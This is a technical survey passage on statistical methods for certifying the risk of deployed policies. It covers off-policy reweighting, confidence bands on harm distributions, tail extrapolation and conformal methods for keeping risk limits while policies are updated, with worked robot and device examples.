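The certificate covers the average over the next m outcomes rather than the underlying distribution, although the two converge as m grows. The operator must choose the measure in advance, and raising the setting must never increase any loss. The tests involved common, moderate losses. With 200 records, no method can rule out a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

### Using another policy's records

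Sometimes the new policy is too dangerous or expensive to test, and the only data come from an older policy. Off-policy estimation reweights these data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, do this for the whole distribution when each case involves a single decision. Each record receives the weight

w = (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy takes it)

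and the estimate of F(x) is the sum of the weights of records with a cost of at most x, divided by n. On average this estimate is correct, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might.

Suppose the old robot chose its speed at random, driving fast in 10% of runs and slowly in the rest, and the new robot always drives fast. Each fast run then has a weight of 10 and each slow run a weight of 0, so only about 100 of 1,000 records are useful.

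| Fast runs in 1,000 records | Weight of each | 95% limit on the accident rate if no fast run had one | DKW margin from the fast runs alone | General margin for weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 0.43 | more than 1 |

The last column uses a formula that Huang and colleagues prove for any mixture of weights. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4w_max × ln(80)/n + 2√(2w₂ × ln(80)/n), where w_max is the largest weight and w₂ is the average squared weight. This margin is much wider than the DKW margin, partly because it must hold for policies that choose between actions in complicated ways.

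**From the curve to risk measures.** A risk measure is L-Lipschitz if changing the distribution function by at most ε at every level changes the measure by at most L × ε. For harm between 0 and D, L is D for the mean and D/q for the average of the worst fraction q. With D = 100 and a margin of ε = 0.043, the error is at most 4.3 for the mean and 86 for the average of the worst 5%. The limits for all L-Lipschitz measures hold simultaneously.

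Quantiles are not Lipschitz. If policy B's accident rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, its 99% quantile jumps from 0 to 100. Spectral measures whose weights grow without bound towards the worst outcome are not Lipschitz either. With the weight 1/(2√(1 − p)), the error can be as large as D√ε, so halving this bound requires a band a quarter as wide, and therefore 16 times as much data.

**Doubly robust estimates.** Reweighting is noisy when a few records carry large weights. A doubly robust estimate starts with a model that predicts the distribution of harm for each situation and action. It averages the model's predictions over the new policy's actions, then uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. If the old policy's probabilities are known, the estimate is correct on average even when the model is wrong. If the analyst has to estimate those probabilities, the result still converges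 to the truth as long as either the estimated probabilities or the model is correct.

In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the doubly robust version needed about a tenth as much data as reweighting to reach the same error. In another, the model was poor when data were scarce, and reweighting did better until the sample grew. But the error bound they prove for the doubly robust version is looser than the one for reweighting and does not depend on how good the model is, so a good model can improve the estimate without improving the certificate.

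**Counting the harmful records.** When harm is rare, adding up the weights of records above a cost level estimates the probability of harm more precisely than adding up the weights of those below it. Suppose 1% of fast runs cause an accident, and 10% of the 1,000 records are fast runs. The estimated probability of a safe run has a standard deviation of about 0.09, mostly because the number of fast runs in the log varies. Adding up the weights of the accident records gives an estimate of the accident rate with a standard deviation of 0.01.

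*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) measured the difference on RouterBench, a set of records for systems that choose which of five language models should answer each request. Certifying that at least 95% of requests stay within a cost budget required about 1,900 records when counting requests over the budget and 26,700 when counting those within it. Certifying 99% required 8,600 and more than 300,000, respectively. These figures apply when the old system chose evenly among the five models. When it chose evenly in only 20% of cases, the largest weight rose from 5 to 25, and the number of records needed to certify 99% by counting requests over the budget rose from 8,600 to about 50,000.

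In simulations, an operator who picked the best-looking policy and certified it on the same data, without correcting for the choice, certified an unsafe policy about 10% of the time, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

### Episodes with many steps

In a sequential task, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. If the old policy takes the new policy's action half the time at each step, only about one ten-step episode in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, and each matching episode has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At 20 steps, about one episode in a million matches.

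Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that no estimator can avoid this problem in general. For large enough n, the expected worst error in the distribution function is, for the hardest problems, at least a constant times

√(E[w²]/n)

where w is the weight of a whole episode. In the ten-step example E[w²] is 1,024, so the old policy's episodes are worth about a thousandth as much as the new policy's own. For CVaR over the worst fraction q, the lower bound is D/q times as large. Reweighting achieves the best possible rate, apart from constant factors.

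A doubly robust estimator can still do much better on some problems. With a perfect model, it has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator in one class of decision processes. It was also more accurate than reweighting in 200-step tests on a cliff walk and a diabetes simulator. But a certificate that relies on this advantage depends on the model being right.

### What no band covers

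**Unseen scenarios.** If test runs and future runs come from the same conditions, a band covers even accidents nobody has imagined, but it limits only their frequency. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) keeps an upper limit on the probability that the next input causes a new kind of failure, and ends testing once that limit is low enough. Like Kaplan and Garrick's residual category, the limit does not show how severe the failure would be. If the tests exclude a scenario, such as a child wandering into the warehouse, the data contain no information about it.

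**Changed conditions.** Suppose a robot has an accident in 0.1% of daytime runs and 2% of night runs. If 10% of the tests are at night, the accident rate in testing is 0.29%. If half of real use is at night, the rate in real use is 1.05%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real operating conditions. Weighting each night test by 5 and each day test by 5/9 would correct the estimate, but only if the tester knows the share of night runs in both testing and real use, and ran some tests at night.

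If 1% of future runs take place in conditions that no test covered, the upper limit on the exceedance curve rises by up to 0.01 at every level of harm. Testing then cannot certify a rate of 1 accident in 10,000 runs, however many test runs finish without one. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) constructs bands that stay valid when the distribution changes during testing, but they describe the average of past conditions rather than the next run. Changing the policy after certification has the same effect as changing the conditions it runs in.

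**Wrongly measured costs.** A band describes the costs the operator recorded. If the sensors detect 80% of accidents, zero recorded accidents in 1,000 runs gives an upper limit on the accident rate of about 0.37% instead of 0.3%. If they never detect one kind of accident, such as a slow chemical leak, the data give no limit on its rate. Cost models learned from human judgements can also miss the highest costs. More runs don't correct these errors and only narrow the band around the wrong curve. The operator can check a random sample of runs by a more reliable method, but for rare harms this sample must also be large.

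### Extrapolating the tail

Statisticians often estimate rare extremes by fitting a curve to the highest observed costs and extending it. Extreme-value theory supplies the usual curve. For many distributions, the probability that cost exceeds a high threshold u by more than y, given that it exceeds u at all, is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail falls. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

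Suppose 10 runs out of 1,000 have a cost above 10, and take σ = 5. The estimated probability of a cost above 100 is about 1.5 in 10 billion if ξ = 0, and 1 in 10,000 if ξ = 0.5. Ten observations are hardly enough to distinguish these two values of ξ, since the expected number of the ten with a cost above 20 is 1.4 if ξ = 0 and 2.5 if ξ = 0.5. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean cost and every CVaR are infinite.

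The method assumes that the threshold is high enough for the approximation to work, that enough costs lie above it to estimate ξ, and that the same mechanism produces both the observed harms and the worse ones. The last assumption is often the weakest. For example, records of scuffed door frames contain no information about how often a shelf will fall, no matter how many the operator collects. Extrapolation also fell short in Schwarzer and Niekum's tests on language models.

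An operator can still use a fitted tail as a warning. If some plausible values of ξ put the policy over its limit, the operator has good reason to collect more data or make the policy safer. If every plausible value keeps it under, concluding that the policy meets its limit still requires assuming that the fitted curve holds beyond the data.

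## Keeping limits while the policy keeps changing

A certificate covers the policy that produced the test runs. Retraining that policy changes how it acts and therefore its distribution of harm, so the certificate no longer applies. The operator also picks the new policy because it looked good on the available data, which biases the choice towards policies whose risk the data understate.

For example, if a policy completes 299 runs without an accident, the operator can certify with 95% confidence that its accident rate is at most 1%. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have accident rates just above 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If the operator tests all 20, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

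When a policy is updated repeatedly, each new version depends on past data and affects the data collected next. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) call this feedback covariate shift. They explain that ordinary reweighting may then be invalid, because it treats each record separately and ignores how earlier records influenced later policies.

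### What a guarantee can promise

Let Rₜ be the true risk, such as the accident rate, of the policy in use after update t, and let α be the limit. A guarantee can take three forms:

- On average: E[Rₜ] ≤ α, averaging over all the data sets that could have led to this policy.
- With high probability: P(Rₜ > α) ≤ δ for each update.
- At all times together: P(Rₜ > α for at least one t) ≤ δ.

Suppose α is 10%, and training produces a policy with a 5% accident rate nine times in ten and a 55% rate otherwise. The average is 10%, so the first guarantee holds, although one deployment in ten is far over the limit. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% rules this out, but it still allows one deployment in 20 to have an accident on every run, so the average could reach 14.5%.

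A guarantee for each update also weakens as updates accumulate. With δ = 5% and 20 independent updates, the chance of at least one breach can reach 64%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines a guarantee that holds at all times for a system that keeps adjusting its prediction sets as calibration data arrive, but those data do not depend on the system's own actions.

### Capping the change from a safe policy

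Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π₀ whose risk is already within the limit, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. They build a compromise between the two:

new policy ∝ min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x))

Here a is an action, x is the situation, and β caps how much more likely an action may become. The sign ∝ means the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. The smallest β gives the safe policy and a large enough β gives the optimised one.

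To choose β, the method takes the following steps:

1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Weight each recorded loss by how much more likely its action is under the capped policy than under the policies that collected the data.
3. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, to stand for the next, unseen case.
4. If the weighted average is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last cap that passed.

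Suppose the safe policy drives a robot fast on 10% of runs and the optimised policy does on 90%. In 1,000 runs under the safe policy, the robot had 8 accidents on 100 fast runs and 9 on 900 slow runs. The limit on the accident rate is 5%.

| Cap β | Fast runs | Estimated accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 4.98% |
| 2 | 67% | 6.3% |
| 9 | 90% | 8.1% |

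At β = 1, each fast run has a weight of 5 and each slow run a weight of 0.56, so the estimate is (40 + 5 + 5)/1,005, where the last 5 in the numerator comes from the imaginary record. Among these caps, the method chooses β = 1. After the rescaling, β is not a strict ceiling, since fast driving is now five times as likely as under the safe policy.

The search goes upwards because risk may rise and fall as the cap loosens, and a search from the top could stop at a setting that passed by luck. Even so, the guarantee has an extra term. If losses lie between 0 and B,

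average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, a limit of 20% becomes 20.8%, which hardly matters. A limit of 0.5% becomes 1.5%, three times as high.

The theorem also requires exact weights. After several updates, these require summing over every possible order of the records, which is impossible for long histories. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat all the past policies as one mixture, an approximation the theorem does not cover. They also assume that the situations keep coming from the same distribution and that the policies' action probabilities are known.

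In one experiment, a model chose which examples to learn from, and some of the examples broke an artificial constraint. On three datasets, the method kept violations at the 20% limit while prediction errors fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. These results suggest that such limits need not slow learning, but limits of 20% and 60% are much looser than serious accidents would require.

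### A safety margin at every round

Guo and colleagues aim for the high-probability guarantee. Their policy has a setting, such as a temperature that controls how random its choices are. At each round, the method does the following:

1. Update the policy on part of the data and list a fixed number of candidate settings.
2. Estimate each candidate's risk from reweighted past losses, again adding a worst-case loss for the next case.
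3. Estimate a margin q large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all the candidates, with probability 1 − δ.
4. Keep the candidates whose estimated risk plus q is at most α, and deploy any one of them. If none qualifies, deploy a known safe policy.

For step 2, the method builds a table with a row for each round's policy and a column for each record. Each entry is the probability that the policy would have taken the recorded action. Sinkhorn iteration, the same rescaling that RAD uses, then makes every row and column add up to one. The last row of the rescaled table approximates the exact weights.

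Step 3 removes the selection bias. Suppose each risk estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A margin of 1.28 points is enough for 90% confidence in one candidate's estimate, but the worst of 20 candidates with independent errors needs 2.56 points. The errors are usually correlated because the candidates share the same records, so a smaller margin is enough. The method estimates that margin by multiplying each record's contribution by a random normal number, noting the largest total among the candidates, and repeating this many times.

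The guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, and for each round separately. It assumes that every action keeps a positive probability and that the changing policies stabilize in a certain technical sense.

The experiments used much less data than that limit implies. The breast cancer diagnosis experiment started with 50 cases, added 20 per round, and allowed a false negative rate of 4% with δ = 10%. The stock investment experiment started with 300 cases and added 50 per round, with a 10% limit on choosing the worst option. Over 500 repetitions of each task, the method met its limits about as often as intended and had lower risk than the other methods tested. Both results also held on a safety question-answering test with a 10% error limit and δ = 20%. In that test, however, the sequence of models was fixed in advance, so past answers did not influence later policies.

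Guo and colleagues also compared their margin with *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats each setting as a hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests. On a medical question-answering task with no policy updates, *Learn then Test* kept the error rate low but discarded many more true statements than their margin did. Its guarantee requires independent data from one distribution, so it may fail when policy updates change the data.

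### Planning the updates in advance

Sometimes an organisation must describe its future updates before it has trained the new models. US regulators, for instance, let makers of AI medical devices submit such plans. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) choose when to update so as to maximise expected performance while keeping the expected number of harmful updates at or below ε. An update is harmful if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces.

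The method needs records of many earlier training runs. For each pair of times i and j, it estimates the value Vᵢⱼ of using policy i until time j, and the fraction Sᵢⱼ of runs in which policy j was worse than policy i. The best total value by time j, with at most b of the budget spent, is then

F(j, b) = max over i < j of { F(i, b − Sᵢⱼ) + Vᵢⱼ }

Suppose the policies trained in periods 1 to 4 have expected values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 per period. An update has a 10% chance of being harmful if the new policy has one more period of training than the old one, 4% if it has two more, and 1% if it has three more. With a budget of 5% for the sum of these probabilities, the best plan is to update once, in period 3, for a total value of 4. A budget of 15% allows two updates and a total value of 5. Updating every period gives 6 but needs a budget of 30%.

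Waiting reduces risk quickly if progress is steady and the noise is normally distributed. If the expected improvement per period is half the standard deviation of the noise, an update has a 2.3% chance of being harmful after 16 periods and a 0.13% chance after 36. Zhou and colleagues show that, over a long horizon of T periods, the best waiting time grows roughly in proportion to log(T/ε), so each tenfold cut in the budget ε adds about the same amount to the wait. If training occasionally fails badly, the normal model may make waiting look safer than it is.

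The budget also limits the probability of at least one harmful update over the whole schedule, because that probability is never more than the expected number of harmful updates. However, this holds for the true probabilities and not necessarily for the estimates. If none of 500 independent training runs shows a harmful update, the probability of one could still be 0.6%, more than half of a budget of 0.01.

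In simulations where progress was large relative to the noise, the method captured 82% of the gain from updating every period with a budget of 0.01, while the best regular schedule captured 53%. In tests on 500 resampled training runs from a large stroke trial, the method did at least as well as every alternative at every budget. This result is nearly automatic, because the comparison used the same estimates that the method optimises.

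The analysis assumes that policies improve on average and that deploying one does not affect the data used to train the next. Zhou and colleagues point out that their budget limits how often updates are harmful but not how harmful they are. An update that raises the average value would count as safe even if it made a rare disaster more likely.

### From one limit to a whole curve

Prinster's and Guo's methods each limit one expected loss, and Zhou and colleagues' method limits one expected count. If the loss is 1 when harm reaches some level and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of reaching that level, which is one point on the exceedance curve.

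For a fixed model, results from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) can already be combined to enforce an entire limit line on average. The paper's method chooses the least cautious setting for which the recorded losses, plus one worst-case loss, average at most α. The paper treats "loss above a given level" as a loss in its own right. It also proves that a system can keep any number of expected losses within their own limits, even infinitely many, by calibrating a setting for each and using the most cautious one. The combined guarantee requires that more caution never increases any loss and that the records and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

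Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, mention a family of losses "indexed by a continuous severity level". Their method also uses risk allowance that the earlier method leaves unused. In an image-labelling test with a single limit of 15%, this raised the average loss from 14.2% to 15.0% and cut the average number of possible labels listed from 10.8 to 8.9.

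The following extension to policy updates is original. It applies the same idea to the cap β:

1. Choose cost levels x₁, …, xₖ and a limit ℓᵢ on P(C ≥ xᵢ) for each.
2. Calibrate a separate cap βᵢ at each level, counting a run as a loss of 1 if its cost is at least xᵢ.
3. Deploy the policy with the smallest of these caps.

In the robot example, suppose all 17 accidents cost at least 10, and one of the eight on fast runs cost 100. The operator allows a cost of 10 or more on at most 5% of runs and a cost of 100 or more on at most 0.5%. The first limit permits β = 1, as before. For the second, the estimated rate is 10/1,005, or 0.995%, with β = 1, and 5/1,002.5, or 0.499%, with β = 1/3. The robot must therefore use β = 1/3 and drive fast on only 25% of runs.

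Half of that 0.499% comes from the one recorded accident and half from the imaginary record. The imaginary record alone adds about 0.1% even under the safe policy, so 1,000 records cannot support a limit below about 1 in 1,000 at any level. If the operator includes a stricter limit, no cap passes and the robot keeps the safe policy.

**When risk never falls as the cap rises**, the smallest of the caps βᵢ can be used at every level. It is never higher than βᵢ, whatever the data, so the risk at level i is no higher than it would be with βᵢ. Any guarantee for level i alone, including its extra stability term, still holds. The robot meets this condition because a higher cap only means more fast runs, which are more dangerous at both levels.

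This argument fails when risk can rise and then fall as β increases. Suppose a robot can wait, overtake or take another route. The safe policy chooses these on 98%, 1% and 1% of runs, and the optimised policy on 1%, 9% and 90%. The robot overtakes on 1% of runs under the safe policy, 47% at β = 9 and 9% at β = 90. If overtaking causes the worst accidents, the calibration for severe harm might permit β = 90 on some data sets. A limit on minor harm could then lower the cap to 9, where severe accidents are far more likely than at 90.

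The upward search gives some protection, because every lower cap also passed on the same data. The steps of Prinster and colleagues' proof then seem to apply to the combined cap, but the stability term can be as large as the sum of the terms for all the levels. This is a serious weakness at levels where the limit is a fraction of a percent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) likewise replaces the missing condition with stability.

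Another option is to extend Guo and colleagues' margin to cover the worst underestimate over all settings and levels. This does not require risk to rise steadily. The designer should first divide each error by its standard deviation. Otherwise, common minor harms will make the margin far too wide for rare severe ones.

### Ten levels or one band

If the limits are fixed in advance and risk never falls as the cap rises, a high-probability guarantee can use the full 5% error allowance at each of ten levels, without dividing it among them. One level is truly the most restrictive, and the combined cap can be too high only if the calibration at that level went wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Similarly, when testing a single policy, one that breaks a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test at that level, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

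The operator must divide the allowance among the ten levels or use a uniform band if it wants to report upper limits that are all valid at once, for example so that a regulator can set the permitted rates later. An upper limit needs only one side of the band, which reduces the DKW margin for 1,000 runs from 0.043 to 0.039.

| Runs at or above the level, out of 1,000 | Upper limit, one level only | Upper limit, ten levels at 0.5% each | Upper limit, DKW band |
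|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.53% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Dividing the allowance is much better for rare harms. The Berk–Jones band that Snell and colleagues use narrows the gap. Its upper limit is below 0.99% when no run reaches the level.

A band has the advantage of covering harms between levels. Ten levels spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 are each 2.15 times the one before, so the operator must make each limit 2.15 times stricter to enforce a limit line with a slope of 1 between them.

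Each policy update adds more statements that must all hold together, but this raises the upper limits only slowly. Collecting fresh runs for each policy is the greater burden. With 20 policies and ten levels, each of the 200 statements gets an error allowance of 0.025%. If each policy completes 1,000 fresh runs without an accident, the upper limit is 0.83%, compared with 0.30% for one policy and one level.

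*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) constructs a confidence band for a policy's whole outcome distribution, using data collected by other, changing policies. The band holds at every quantile and at all times simultaneously, so the operator can stop whenever the evidence is sufficient. But the policy under evaluation must stay fixed, and the method does not choose the next one. *MultiRisk* (2025) controls several expected losses by setting thresholds one after another, also without updating the policy. No published method appears to combine a limit on the whole distribution with policies that learn from their own data.

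### When safe actions reveal too little

Better statistics cannot help if safe behaviour never produces the evidence needed to justify a bolder policy. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, gives the example of a device that may be healthy or worn. The controller can learn which it is only from noisy readings. Running the device harder earns more reward and makes the readings more informative, but brings a worn device closer to overheating.

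Suppose the device can run at any power u from 0 to 1 for 1,000 rounds, earning u each round. A worn device fails once the sum of u² exceeds 4. Each reading has mean u if the device is worn and 0 if it is healthy, with noise variance 1. A healthy device could earn 1,000, but a controller that stays safe for a worn device can earn at most √(1,000 × 4), or about 63.

The controller can gather at most 4/2 = 2 units of information before leaving the safe range, however long it waits. Saligrama's bound then limits how often it can recognise a healthy device and run it harder. If it may mistake a worn device for a healthy one 5% of the time, it can recognise at most about 82% of healthy devices. If it may make that mistake only one time in a million, the limit falls to about 18%.

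The outcome is different when a safe action is informative and repeatable. In another of Saligrama's examples, braking as hard as possible is the safest action for a vehicle and also gives information about the condition of its brakes. The average loss from uncertainty about the brakes then shrinks towards zero over time.
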